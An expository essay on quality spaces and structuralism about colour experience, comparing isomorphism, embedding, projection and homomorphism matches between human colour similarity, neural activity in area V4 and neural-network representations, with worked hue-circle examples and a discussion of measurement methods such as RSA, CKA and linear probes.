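# When human quality structure is only part of a machine's representation: embedding, isomorphism and shared experience

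## Quality spaces, and what it means for one structure to contain another

A quality space is a map of the qualities in one domain of experience, such as colours or musical pitches. Distance on the map stands for judged dissimilarity, so orange lies close to red, which people judge to be similar, and far from blue, which they judge to be very different. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, trace attempts to represent experience mathematically back to at least 1860. Philosophers took an interest because a map of colours seems to record something about what seeing colours is like, in a form they can write down and compare.

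Researchers now extend the comparison to machines. A language or vision model is a neural network that turns each input, such as a word or an image, into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of that input. Researchers can measure the distance between two such lists, as they can between two points on a map, and so check whether a network arranges colours as people do. Sometimes it does, though only along a few of the representation's thousands of dimensions. Whether such a partial match would amount to sharing any of the structure of human experience depends a good deal on what counts as a match and on how the remaining dimensions affect the distances.

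### From similarity judgements to a map

To map colours, researchers first collect judgements of how similar colour samples are. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) lists the usual methods: people rate the similarity of two samples directly, pick the odd one out of three, or arrange many samples so that similar ones lie together. Response times can also serve as an indirect measure. The result is a table with a row and a column for each colour, in which each cell gives the similarity of one pair. The number of different pairs grows quickly, from six for four colours to 1,225 for fifty.

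Similarities are not yet distances. For many features, judged similarity falls off exponentially with distance, a regularity known as Shepard's law after the psychologist Roger Shepard. In its simplest form, with s for similarity and d for distance,

s = e^(−d), and so d = −ln s.

Two colours with a similarity of 0.5 then lie 0.69 apart, and two with a similarity of 0.25 lie twice as far apart, at 1.39. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) arranges points in a few dimensions so that the distances between them match those in the table as closely as possible. For colours, hue, brightness and saturation account for most of the structure in the distances, and people can rate similarity along each of these three dimensions separately.

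Colour scientists built CIELAB, a standard space of this general kind, so that distance roughly tracks perceived difference. It gives each colour a lightness *L*, a position *a* between green and red, and a position *b* between blue and yellow. In its basic version, the difference between two colours is √(Δ*L*² + Δ*a*² + Δ*b*²). Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, calls CIELAB the closest approximation available to a space of consciously experienced colours. He also argues that no such space is simply given in experience, since different conventions for building one lead to different spaces.

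A distance function, or metric, must give zero for a point and itself and a positive number for any two different points. It must also give the same number in both directions, and going through a third point must never be shorter than going directly. The ordinary distance between lists of numbers in a neural network meets these conditions automatically, which is one reason for caution. Kleiner and Ludwig show how little follows from meeting them. If a distance d satisfies the conditions, so does d multiplied by any positive constant, and changing the conditions allows stranger functions, such as (f(a) + f(b)) · d(a, b) for an arbitrary positive function f. They propose that a structure belongs to experience only if it corresponds to some aspect of experience that changes if and only if a change of experience breaks the structure.

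Researchers also have to infer the space of experiences from people's judgements about objects, such as coloured chips or pictures. This inference looks fairly safe for colour chips. Researchers have also built similarity spaces for faces, emotions and the meanings of thoughts, but Fleming and Shea leave open whether people judge these by how the experience feels or by something else they know about the item.

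### Why relations might matter to experience

Structuralism about experience is the view that what an experience is like is fixed by its relations to other experiences. On this view, red is defined by how near it is to orange, how far it is from green, and so on, and a full list of these relations would be a complete description of red. Two systems that matched in structure would then also match in what their experiences are like, and a very close match would leave little room for a hidden difference.

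In *Phenomenal Structuralism* (2012), Chalmers represents a colour experience by three numbers between −1 and 1, which give its place on a red-green axis, a yellow-blue axis and a brightness axis. A simplified visual field is then a function that assigns three such numbers to every position in a two-dimensional plane. The structuralist holds that a specification of this kind describes the experience completely.

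Chalmers thinks a purely structural description of an experience leaves something out. The numbers (1, 0, 1) describe a pure red if the axes are ordered red, blue, brightness, but a pure blue if they are ordered blue, red, brightness. Labelling an axis "redness" removes the ambiguity, but the description then relies on the quality it was supposed to replace. This is a version of the inverted spectrum, the old puzzle about whether another person might see your red where you see green without any difference in what either of you does or says. Chalmers adds Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist confined to a black-and-white room, who could learn every structural fact about seeing a rose and still not know what it is like. A structuralist can look for further relations that distinguish the axes, or can deny, as Chalmers expects Rudolf Carnap would have done, that there is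 anything more for Mary to learn.

Kleiner offers a test for the relational part of this dispute. An automorphism of a space rearranges its points while leaving every relation intact. If relations alone pick out each point, the only automorphism is the trivial one, which moves nothing. Kleiner takes structuralism about a domain to be true exactly when the domain has no other automorphism.

To apply the test to four hues on a circle, put red at (1, 0), yellow at (0, 1), green at (−1, 0) and blue at (0, −1). Adjacent hues are √2, or about 1.41, apart, and opposite hues are 2 apart. A quarter turn sends red to yellow, yellow to green, green to blue and blue to red without changing any distance. Eight such rearrangements preserve the distances, counting the one that moves nothing, so the distances cannot determine which point is red. Human colour space is much less regular. CIELAB is lopsided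 enough, in Kleiner's view, that the symmetries needed for a clean inversion may not exist, and adding pleasantness or other felt attributes of colours might remove more of them.

Extra dimensions can help a structuralist settle which quality is which. Suppose that yellow gets a third coordinate of 1, perhaps because the most vivid yellow is lighter than the most vivid red, green or blue, while the other three get 0. Yellow is now 1.73 from red and green and 2.24 from blue, and no other hue has that set of distances. Of the eight exchanges, only the trivial one and the swap of red with green still preserve every distance. A match that leaves out the dimensions beyond the hue circle may therefore lose information the structuralist needs.

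Structuralists and those with related views also disagree about which relations affect an experience's character. Fleming and Shea distinguish a "whole-structure" view, on which the entire quality space affects the character of each experience in it, from an "instantiated relations" view, on which only relations between qualities present in one's experience at the time contribute. They compare the whole-structure view to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen. If the map were larger or smaller, the dot would convey something different. On this view, if one kind of flash were all that an animal was capable of seeing, the flash would not look red, blue or any other specific colour to it. The instantiated-relations view is more like a thermometer, where the column of mercury belongs to an ordered system of possible readings but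 a single reading does not represent the others.

A researcher who rejects structuralism can still study the structure of experience. Chalmers is sympathetic to a methodological version of structuralism, on which the science of consciousness should concentrate on structural properties whether or not there are others. Fleming and Shea likewise hold that similarity structure can guide the search for the neural basis of experience even if it is only a contingent feature of that experience. On this approach, when everyone already takes a person to be conscious, a match between the structure of their brain activity and the structure of their colour judgements is evidence about where in the brain the experience arises.

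We can't make that last assumption about a machine. A structural match bears on what experience is like only if there is experience, and finding the match does not show that there is. Quality spaces nevertheless appear in one prominent attempt to assess AI systems for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises a 2023 report in which Butlin, Long and colleagues drew 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, and saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems that satisfied the indicators.

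One indicator on their list is sparse and smooth coding that generates a quality space. "Sparse" means that relatively few neurons represent each quality, and "smooth" means that the code varies continuously instead of sorting stimuli into absolute categories. The indicator comes from perceptual reality monitoring theory, according to which a perceptual state becomes conscious when a monitoring mechanism classes it as reliable rather than noise. The theory also treats qualities as necessary for consciousness and explains them by what the system can and cannot tell apart. A quality space is therefore on the list because consciousness would require one, not because having one makes a state conscious. The indicator doesn't require the space to resemble the human one.

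Butlin, Long and colleagues think that AI systems may meet this condition rather easily, since all deep neural networks use smooth representation spaces and familiar training techniques can make them sparse. That limits its weight as evidence. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), their later article, indicators inform one's degree of belief that a system is conscious, and a commentary, *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, writes the idea out in odds. The odds of consciousness after observing an indicator equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

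P(indicator | conscious) / P(indicator | not conscious).

If nearly every deep network has the indicator, conscious or not, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly move.

### Four ways for structures to correspond

The distance between colours a and b in the human quality space is d(a, b). In some other structure, such as a network's representation, f(a) is the point that stands for a, and D is the distance between points.

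An isomorphism pairs the two structures off completely. Each colour has its own point, each point belongs to a colour, and for every pair

D(f(a), f(b)) = d(a, b).

Since the unit of measurement is arbitrary, one usually allows a single constant factor, the same for all pairs.

An embedding satisfies the same equation, but some points in the target correspond to nothing in the original structure. For example, a flat map lying on a table is embedded in the room. The distances between its towns stay the same, but most points in the room are not on the map.

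In a projection match the equation fails for D and holds only after one has discarded or reweighted some dimensions. If f₁(a), f₂(a) and so on are the coordinates of f(a), one looks for weights w₁, w₂, … of zero or more such that

√( Σ wᵢ (fᵢ(a) − fᵢ(b))² ) = d(a, b).

A weight of zero discards a dimension. One may rotate the axes first, because the directions that carry colour need not line up with single units of the network. When all that one does is to keep some dimensions and drop the rest, Pythagoras' theorem states what the choice hides:

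D² = (distance in the kept dimensions)² + (distance in the surrounding dimensions)².

The surrounding dimensions are those that play no part in the match. If they add nothing to the distance between any two colours, the projection match is also an embedding. Otherwise, the full distances differ from the human ones, slightly or greatly.

A homomorphism preserves relations, but it may merge several items into one and may leave parts of the target unused. Distances make this slightly awkward. A mapping that keeps every distance exactly cannot merge two colours, because the merged pair would lie at distance zero. So one has to preserve something looser, for example the relation "at most r apart" for every value of r, which comes to

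D(f(a), f(b)) ≤ d(a, b).

A mapping could send red and yellow to a point "warm" and green and blue to a point "cool", with the two points 1.41 apart. It is a homomorphism in this sense because no pair of hues has moved further apart, even though red can no longer be distinguished from yellow, or green from blue. A mapping that sends all four hues to a single point also qualifies, so a homomorphism can preserve almost no structure.

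Consciousness researchers do not always keep these relations separate. Kleiner observes that when they speak of an isomorphism between experience and the brain, they usually mean an isomorphism onto the image, the part of the physical domain that the mapping reaches. They could hardly mean anything stronger, because the physical domain has far more elements than experience and much richer relations among them. An isomorphism onto the image is an embedding as defined above, provided that the distances it preserves are those of the larger space.

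He also gives a reason for running the mapping from experience to the physical, where some other researchers run it the opposite way. A function in mathematics must assign a target to every element of its source. Many neural mechanisms have nothing to do with conscious experience, so a function that starts from the physical side would have no target for them. One could excuse it from covering those elements. But one already has to excuse it from respecting all the physical relations, since experience has nothing to answer to most of them. With both exemptions in place, a homomorphism always exists: whatever state or relation would spoil the match, one can leave it out. To assert that there is one is then to say nothing. In the other direction every experience must have a physical counterpart, and the counterparts must stand in the same structure as the experiences, which is a claim that could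 turn out false. (Kleiner has a separate complaint, that such mappings do not explain the structure they preserve.)

Even after choosing a direction, one still has to say which physical relation should correspond to similarity. A network might have a perfect hue circle in two of its thousand dimensions. Distance over all thousand may be the natural choice, but the circle may be badly distorted by that measure. If one uses distance within the two dimensions instead, the network contains an exact copy of the human structure. The difference between an embedding and a projection match therefore depends on which distance one chooses.

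Chalmers faces a related difficulty, known as Newman's problem. If any function from experiences to numbers counts as a dimension of experience, then any collection of experiences will fit the structuralist's specification, as long as it has no more members than there are real numbers. He therefore admits only dimensions that correspond to natural or fundamental aspects of experience. Networks seem to need a similar restriction. If later stages of a network use two dimensions separately from the rest when they process colour, that is a fair reason to single those two out. It is a much better reason than a researcher having found them by searching for a hue circle.

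### The four hues with extra coordinates

Suppose the four points on the hue circle are all given the same third coordinate, say 5. Every difference in that coordinate is zero, so adjacent hues remain 1.41 apart and opposite hues 2. The circle is now in a three-dimensional space and has kept its shape, and this is an embedding. In a language model, a dimension that encoded whether the text was in English would act like the third coordinate, provided that all the colour words appeared in English sentences. A representation can have thousands of dimensions that encode other things and have the same value for every colour, and the colour structure inside it will be intact.

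Suppose red, yellow, green and blue also have third coordinates of 0, 3, 0 and 3, representing some feature that separates yellow and blue from red and green. Adjacent hues now differ by 3 in the third coordinate, so the distance between them is √(1 + 1 + 9), or about 3.32. Opposite hues have the same third coordinate and remain 2 apart. Red is therefore closer to green than to yellow, which reverses the original order. Dropping the third coordinate still recovers the original circle exactly, so this is a projection match but not an embedding.

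The change is gradual. If the four hues have third coordinates 0, h, 0 and h, adjacent hues are √(2 + h²) apart, while opposite hues stay 2 apart. When h is small, adjacent hues are still closer together than opposite ones, as in the human order. At h = √2 (about 1.41), all six distances equal 2 and the hues form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. When h is larger, adjacent hues are farther apart than opposite ones, even though the two coordinates that hold the circle have not changed.

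Surrounding dimensions can also make the distances in a structure more alike without changing their order. Suppose each hue has an extra dimension of its own, in which its value is 3 and every other hue's is 0. Any two hues then differ by 3 in two of the extra dimensions, which adds 18 to every squared distance. Adjacent hues are now √20, or 4.47, apart, and opposite hues √22, or 4.69. Green is still further from red than yellow is, but only by about 5 per cent, compared with 41 per cent on the original circle. Idiosyncratic facts about each colour word, which a language model is likely to store, could have roughly this effect.

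People who agree on the geometry can still disagree about how much the reversal matters, depending on their view of experience. A structuralist who takes the full distance as the physical counterpart of similarity should say that a system with the alternating coordinates has a different quality space from the human one, where red resembles green more than it resembles yellow. Someone who thinks that only the two hue dimensions contribute to colour experience would say that the quality spaces are the same and that the third coordinate belongs to something else in the system.

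### How researchers measure a match

Five techniques recur in this research, and they treat the surrounding dimensions very differently.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two tables of pairwise dissimilarities for the same items by correlating their entries. One table might come from human judgements and the other from activity in a brain or a network. Because the tables contain only distances, researchers can compare systems with different numbers of dimensions without matching individual neurons to units. RSA usually computes the network's distances over all its dimensions, so those outside the part that matches human quality structure get full weight.

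Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two tables, but of similarities. One subtracts the average representation from every item, takes the inner product of each pair of items to form a table K for one system and a table L for the other, and computes

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. This linear version runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a representation or rescaling it uniformly does not change the score. All dimensions enter here too, and those along which the items spread widely dominate the result.

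A linear probe is a linear map that researchers fit to predict known values, such as CIELAB coordinates, from a network's internal activations. The fit gives useful dimensions large weights and can give the rest a weight of zero, so a probe ignores surrounding dimensions by design. What it tests for is a projection match. That makes it sensitive to structure that RSA would miss, and also easy to satisfy. Take the hues with alternating coordinates and write (x, y, z) for a hue's position. The formulas

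u = (x − y + 1)/2 − z/3 and v = (y − x + 1)/2 − z/3

send red to (1, 0), green to (0, 1), yellow to (−1, 0) and blue to (0, −1). That is a perfect circle with the hues in the wrong order, red opposite yellow and next to green, and a probe would find it as readily as the true one. Four points in three dimensions, unless they happen to lie in a plane, can be fitted to any four targets whatever. A few dozen colours in a representation with thousands of dimensions are in the same position, and the bare existence of a projection match then says as little as Kleiner's doubly partial homomorphism. The usual safeguard is to fit the probe on some colours and test it on others that played no part in the fitting.

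Procrustes alignment rotates one set of points to fit another as closely as possible, and in some versions also rescales it by a single factor. It cannot shrink one dimension without shrinking the others, so when researchers apply it to a whole representation, variation along the surrounding dimensions counts as misfit. For the alternating hues, the best alignment with the flat circle leaves 9 of the 13 units of squared spread unaccounted for. Many analyses, however, reduce a representation to a few dimensions first, and the alignment then compares only the dimensions that were kept.

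MDS, used above to build the human map, can also map a network's distances. It drops whatever does not fit into the few dimensions allowed, and a researcher looking for colour cannot control what it drops. Classical MDS keeps the directions in which the points spread most, which may not be the ones that carry colour. For example, a two-dimensional map of the alternating hues would keep the third coordinate, where the spread is largest, and only one direction across the hue circle, so yellow and blue might land on the same spot.

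The table gives the results for the three arrangements of the four hues, compared each time with the flat circle.

| Extra coordinates | Adjacent hues | Opposite hues | RSA correlation | Linear CKA | Linear probe for the true circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same value for all four hues | 1.41 | 2 | 1 | 1 | exact |
| 0, 3, 0, 3 | 3.32 | 2 | −1 | 0.30 | exact |
| A separate dimension for each hue, value 3 | 4.47 | 4.69 | 1 | 0.87 | exact |

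The probe score is the same in every row, so a successful probe does not distinguish an embedding from a representation in which the similarities are reversed. RSA detects the reversal, but it gives the diluted circle a perfect score, because adding a constant to every entry in a table does not affect a correlation, and here the two distinct values only moved closer together. CKA separates all three cases, though a score of 0.30 does not by itself show that the order is reversed. Establishing an embedding therefore requires examining the distances themselves.

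### Two senses of local and global

People who ask whether sameness of structure is a local or a global matter may have either of two contrasts in mind.

Two structures within a single domain can agree on near neighbours but differ in their overall distances. If the hue circle is stretched along its red-green axis, so that red sits at (1.5, 0) and green at (−1.5, 0), adjacent hues are 1.80 apart, yellow and blue are still 2 apart, and red and green are 3 apart. Each hue keeps the same two nearest neighbours, so a measure based only on neighbours, such as a neighbour-overlap score, shows complete agreement. But red and green are now 1.5 times as far apart as yellow and blue, and the RSA correlation with the original circle falls to 0.75. On the whole-structure view, this difference should matter even to the experience of a single hue, because a change in a distant part of the space is supposed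 to alter what each point in it is like.

The other contrast is between one domain and a whole mind. A system might agree with people about every distance between colours but differ from them completely on sounds, pains and everything else. Whether that would undermine the match in colour depends on whether the domains form one connected structure. Fleming and Shea suspect that they do not. People find it hard to say whether two things are more alike in colour than two others are in size, and if such judgements prove inconsistent, colour and size probably lie in separate spaces with no distance defined between them. Fleming and Shea want more experiments before relying on this, and note that people can make some judgements across domains, such as matching sounds to shapes.

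If human domains are separate, comparing them with a network's representation one at a time loses nothing. Any two of the network's activation vectors have a distance, even the vector for a colour and the vector for a size, but distances across domains would have no human counterpart. If instead colours get part of their character from their relations to warmth, mood or pleasantness, as Kleiner's remark about the felt attributes of colours allows, a perfect match on colour alone would still omit some of the relations that make red what it is for a person.

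## Colour in the human brain

Hardly anyone doubts that people experience colour, so the human brain can serve as a standard in a way that no machine yet can. Researchers can check how closely neural activity follows the quality space in a system that has experience.

### A hue circle in area V4

Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, showed eight colours to five people while recording their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The colours lay at equal steps around a circle in CIELAB, equally light and equally far from grey. Each appeared for 1.5 seconds as a pattern of slowly drifting rings, eight times per run, and each person completed three to five sessions of eight to ten runs. Meanwhile, the participants watched a stream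 of black and white letters at the centre of the screen and pressed a button whenever a black K came straight after a white one. Nobody asked them how similar the colours looked. The comparison therefore uses CIELAB, a general standard, to represent human quality structure, and the participants' own quality spaces may have differed from it.

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, which were 3 mm on each side in Brouwer and Heeger's study. They estimated each voxel's response to each colour and analysed each visual area separately. V1 is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, V4 and its neighbour VO1 come later, and MT+ responds mainly to motion. An area's average response did not depend reliably on the colour, so any information about colour had to be in the pattern across its voxels.

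They first trained a classifier to tell from a pattern which of the eight colours the person was seeing. Guessing would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time. With everyone's data combined, the classifier reached 93 per cent in V1, 73 per cent in V2, V3 and V4, 48 per cent in VO1 and 32 per cent in MT+. If only the amount of recoverable colour information mattered, V1 would be the best candidate for the seat of colour experience.

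The arrangement of the response patterns reflected colour similarity better in V4 than in V1. Brouwer and Heeger used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the patterns varied most and the direction at right angles to it that accounted for most of the remaining variation, then plotted the patterns along these two directions. In V4 the eight colours formed a nearly circular loop that never crossed itself, and VO1 gave a similar loop with one colour out of place. In V1 the responses to each colour clustered more tightly than in V4, which is why the classifier did so well there, but neighbouring clusters did not always belong to similar colours.

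To measure this, they took each colour's two nearest neighbours in the plot, counted how many were also its neighbours on the hue circle, and divided the total for all eight colours by the maximum of 16. The result, which they called "progression", was highest in V4 and VO1. When they treated the five people as separate cases, progression was higher in V4 than in V1 (p = 0.04) and clustering was higher in V1 than in V4 (p = 0.02), which is fairly modest evidence from a small group. Progression takes into account only nearest neighbours, so a high score does not show that V4 preserves the distances between hues, even within the two dimensions plotted.

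V1 carries a lot of colour information, but its patterns do not preserve the colour circle. To investigate why, Brouwer and Heeger simulated voxels that respond to differences between the signals of the retina's three types of cone cell. The simulated patterns lost the circle in much the same way. CIELAB is a warped version of this cone-based space. Two greens that are close together in CIELAB can produce quite different cone signals, while the stretch from yellow to red takes up far more of CIELAB than of the cone space. Brouwer and Heeger call the resemblance between the simulation and V1 tentative because the simulation reproduced only some features of the data.

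In another test, which did not depend on PCA, they modelled each voxel as a weighted mixture of six idealised channels, each tuned to a range of hues, and left one colour at a time out of the data used to fit the weights. Accuracy was lower for the omitted colours than for the fitted ones in V1 (45 per cent, down from 81), V2 (43, down from 64) and V3 (34, down from 61), but did not drop significantly in V4. This is probably because the V4 pattern for orange lies about halfway between the patterns for red and yellow, so a missing hue can be interpolated from its neighbours.

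Later work supports the link between V4 and the hue circle but suggests that the geometry is less fixed. *Population Code Dynamics in Categorical Perception* describes a 2013 experiment in which Brouwer and Heeger had people name the colours they saw. During naming, two colours from the same category, such as two greens, produced more similar activity patterns in V4 and VO1 than colours from different categories. A structuralist would need to know whether colours from the same category also looked more alike during naming. If they did not, distances in V4 can change without a change in the quality space.

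V1's lead in decoding may be partly due to fMRI itself. Brouwer and Heeger warned that fMRI decoding depends on how unevenly an area's colour-selective cells are distributed, because the signals from an even mixture within each voxel cancel out. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* reports a study that imaged the surface of the cortex in monkeys, using the same number of pixels from each area, and decoded eight hues better from V4 than from V1 in every animal. In *Decoding visual colour from scalp electroencephalography measurements*, Hajonides, Nobre and colleagues also found that colour signals recorded from the scalp fit a continuous colour space. Those signals came from the back of the head, on the side opposite the stimulus, and are too coarse to single out V4.

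### How many other dimensions there are

The loop in V4 takes up two dimensions of a much larger set of measurements. Brouwer and Heeger combined about 4,500 V1 voxels across people and sessions, and needed about 30 principal components to account for 68 per cent of the variance. The first two accounted for only about 11 per cent.

Most of what remains in such data could be noise, and using only eight hues limits the rest. The average patterns for eight hues span at most seven dimensions once their overall mean is subtracted. If two of these hold the hue circle, the patterns can differ in at most five others. Brouwer and Heeger also standardised each voxel's responses within every run, which removes any response the voxel gives equally to all colours, though such responses would not have disturbed the circle anyway. So we can learn little from the number of voxels or neurons about whether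 V4 contains an embedding of the hue circle or only a projection match. That depends on how far apart the hues lie in the remaining dimensions, which a plot of the first two components leaves out.

Recordings from individual neurons give a better idea of how many dimensions the cortex uses. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded from roughly 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while showing them 2,800 natural images. To separate signal from noise, they used a version of PCA that counts only variation repeated when the animal sees the same image again. The variance of the *n*th component was proportional to 1/*n*.

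A 1/*n* law has a long tail. With 1,000 components, the total variance is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.49 times that of the first component. The first two components hold 20 per cent of the variance, so a two-dimensional picture of activity like this would miss most of the reliable signal. The first ten hold 39 per cent. Components 101 to 1,000 are each tiny but together hold 31 per cent.

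Researchers still dispute how long the tail is. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) used new methods for estimating the signal from noisy recordings and found that the early and later components of mouse V1 shrink with different exponents. The later components shrink faster than 1/*n*, so the code is substantially lower-dimensional and concentrated in the early components. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, a reanalysis of the 2019 data that also allowed for curved arrangements, estimated about 150 dimensions. For a random subset of 32 images, the estimate fell to about 15. The number of dimensions therefore depends heavily on how varied the stimuli are, and a study with eight hues of equal lightness could not have found 150.

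The evidence from primates agrees but is more limited. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent close to one in macaque V1, using only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues that studies of people and monkeys have concentrated on the leading dimensions, often to reduce the data, and that understanding the whole code requires looking beyond them. By any of these estimates, visual cortex uses many more dimensions than a hue circle needs.

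### What structuralists require of neural activity

Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, turned Brouwer and Heeger's kind of comparison into a rule. A neural correlate of an experience is, roughly, the minimal neural state sufficient for that experience. Many brain states accompany an experience without being its basis, for example because they come slightly earlier or share a cause with it. To exclude these, Fink and colleagues propose the structural similarity constraint, which requires the neural basis of a family of experiences to share the structure of that family's quality space. Under this constraint, activity that lacks the structure is a "mere statistical" correlate, even if it reliably accompanies the experiences.

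Under this constraint, the 2009 data favour V4 and count against V1 and MT+. Fink and colleagues treat V1 as a likely earlier stage of colour processing. They call the test comparative because V4 matches the hue circle better than the other areas measured, but not perfectly. They report that the 2013 experiment, which used a different colour space, also found the best match in V4. However, they recommend mapping each person's quality space before looking for its neural basis, which Brouwer and Heeger did not do in 2009.

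The constraint allows much neural structure to have no match in experience. Fink and colleagues expect a surjective homomorphism from the neural domain to the phenomenal one, which means that every experience has at least one neural state mapped to it, and several neural states may map to the same experience. They want this latitude because a person may go on seeing colours as before when some neurons die and others take over. The mapping also allows for neural dimensions that make no difference to experience, since two states that differ only along those dimensions map to the same colour.

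Lyre's later version of the view applies the mapping to self-organised neural maps, which are arrangements of cells that form through the brain's own activity and place related responses in an orderly relation. The structure of such a map is supposed to be homomorphic to the structure of the qualities. To answer Newman's problem, that almost anything fits if any relation may count, Lyre also appeals to relations in space and time, which restricts the relations that may count on the neural side. A map can still have more structure than the qualities, since a homomorphism onto the quality space may assign different states of the map to the same quality.

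The amount of distortion a homomorphism in this direction permits depends on the relation it has to preserve. If the relation is "at most r apart", for every r, then every projection onto a hue circle qualifies, because dropping coordinates never moves two points further apart. That includes the projection of the four hues with alternating third coordinates. If the relation is "closer to this than to that", the mapping fails for those hues, because red is closer to green than to yellow on the neural side but closer to yellow in experience. Fink and colleagues leave open whether the structure has to be metrical. They ask that neural states preserve the grouping of experiences "in some respect", which would cover either relation.

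Kleiner warns that a homomorphism always exists if one may leave out whatever would spoil it. That warning applies here too, but Brouwer and Heeger avoided the worst of the problem by making two choices before anyone knew where the hue circle would appear. They drew the boundaries of most visual areas from separate scans of how each area maps the visual field, and they looked first at the two components with the most variance.

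### The parity argument

These findings suggest a defence of partial matches in machines. The visual cortex has many dimensions that a quality space for hue lacks, yet people experience colour. If extra dimensions alone prevented a machine from sharing the structure of human colour experience, they would prevent the human brain from having that structure too. The brain clearly does have it, so extra dimensions alone cannot rule a machine out.

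This argument succeeds against anyone who demands an isomorphism between the hue circle and a machine's whole representation, because no human visual area would pass the same test. Even in V4, the best case, researchers recover a circle only after setting aside most of the measured variation.

It doesn't follow that an embedding or a projection match is sufficient for experience. The brain may have both a hue circle in V4 and other features that experience requires, and the argument gives no reason to think that a machine with the circle also has those other features. The argument therefore removes an objection to machine experience without providing positive support for it.

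Parity also does not support every kind of partial match equally. If the full distances between hues in V4 followed the human order, the human case would be close to an embedding. It would then not support the case for a machine whose surrounding dimensions put red nearer to green than to yellow. To settle this, researchers would need to compare noise-corrected distances over all of V4's dimensions with similarity judgements by the same people.

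Fink and colleagues' treatment of V1 is a further problem for the view that a projection match is enough. Brouwer and Heeger searched all pairs of V1's components and found some with high progression, but the best pair explained less than 2 per cent of the variance, and its responses to each colour were poorly clustered. Thirty components make 435 pairs, so the search could have turned up an orderly one by luck. But if V1 did contain a faint, genuine hue circle, anyone who thinks a projection match is enough would have to accept that V1 has the structure of colour experience. Fink and colleagues set V1 aside because its main variation follows a different order. By that standard, a language model with a hue circle in a minor part of its activity resembles V1 more than V4. One might object that a structure's share of the variance matters less than whether later processing uses it, in which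 case a faint circle could count for more than a prominent one.

Some of the brain's surplus structure surely carries other experiences. Neurons in visual cortex respond to position, orientation and brightness as well as colour, and people experience those features too. A critic could therefore drop the demand for an isomorphism with the hue circle and ask instead that every dimension of a representation correspond to something in experience. A brain might pass this test, but a language model that stores the spelling and frequency of the word "red" alongside the hue it names would seem to fail, unless it also experienced spelling and frequency.

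Unconscious processing would serve the parity argument better, because the brain would then have structure that matches nothing in experience. Much neural activity is unconscious, and *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* cites responses that persist without awareness in blindsight, anaesthesia and visual masking, where a second image keeps people from noticing the first. These cases show that neural activity can occur without reported experience, but not that the cells underlying someone's experience of red also carry structure the person does not experience at the time. If the unconscious activity occurs in other cells, as Fink and colleagues believe is the case for V1, the critic can exclude it by defining the relevant system more narrowly.

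Noise helps least. Suppose each response contains independent noise with a total variance of σ². The expected squared distance between the responses to two colours is then

(distance without noise)² + 2σ².

Random noise in the brain adds the same amount to the distance between every pair of colours, so the order of the distances survives, as it did when each hue had an extra dimension of its own. Averaging over repeated presentations reduces this noise. A machine's extra structure can be systematic, and averaging would not remove it, because a language model given the same sentence twice will normally compute the same activations. So the fact that a brain keeps its quality space under random noise doesn't show that a machine would keep it if its extra dimensions consistently changed the order of the distances between colours.

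Stringer and colleagues' results in mice do not show which of these possibilities is right. Their method was designed to exclude noise, and the 1/*n* pattern persisted when they removed the corresponding regularity from the images, so the pattern was not simply inherited from the images. But the images were rich natural scenes, and a mouse may experience much of what its cortex encodes about them. The high dimensionality shows that visual cortex encodes more than hue, but not how much of the rest is unconscious.

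### Whether a matching structure explains anything

Kleiner accepts that researchers can describe experience with mathematical structures, but he objects to assuming that a structure-preserving mapping links these structures to the brain. Such a mapping needs a structure on both sides. If only the brain's structure were given, one could pair experiences with brain states in any way, then define the relations among experiences to make that pairing structure-preserving. If both structures are given, the mapping does not explain where the structure of experience came from.

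He adds that these mappings pair individual points, such as a hue with a pattern of activity, and that the relations on either side act as conditions the pairing must meet. To explain or predict the structure of colour experience, a theory would have to specify which of the possible structures a brain produces, and how this would change if the brain were different. Kleiner compares this to a computer game, whose code determines the scene on the screen although nothing in the code has the scene's visual structure. The physical basis of colour experience might determine its structure just as indirectly. Integrated information theory already uses an algorithm that is not a homomorphism to compute a structure for experience from a physical system. Assuming a structure-preserving mapping would rule that theory out without any test.

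A structuralist can accept part of this. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* (Kob, 2023) defends structuralism as a method for finding where the brain encodes qualities, and separates the method from the philosophical thesis. For that purpose, it helps to have one structure for colour and another for brain activity. Colour scientists built CIELAB without looking at V4, and the V4 patterns came from people whose task was to detect the letter K. The two structures could easily have failed to match, as CIELAB and the V1 patterns did.

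The structuralist needs a rule as well as a mapping to do more than locate the neural basis. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* defends the view that the structures of experience correspond systematically to a subset of neural structures and are grounded in them, meaning that the structures of experience exist in virtue of the neural ones. Suppose a researcher fixes the brain area and the measure of neural distance in advance and proposes that this distance determines how dissimilar two colours look. The proposal then picks out a structure for each brain. It implies that if someone's neural patterns for red and orange were further apart, the two colours would look less alike to that person, which is the sort of information Kleiner says an explanation requires. Researchers could test the proposal by scanning new people and then collecting their similarity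 judgements.

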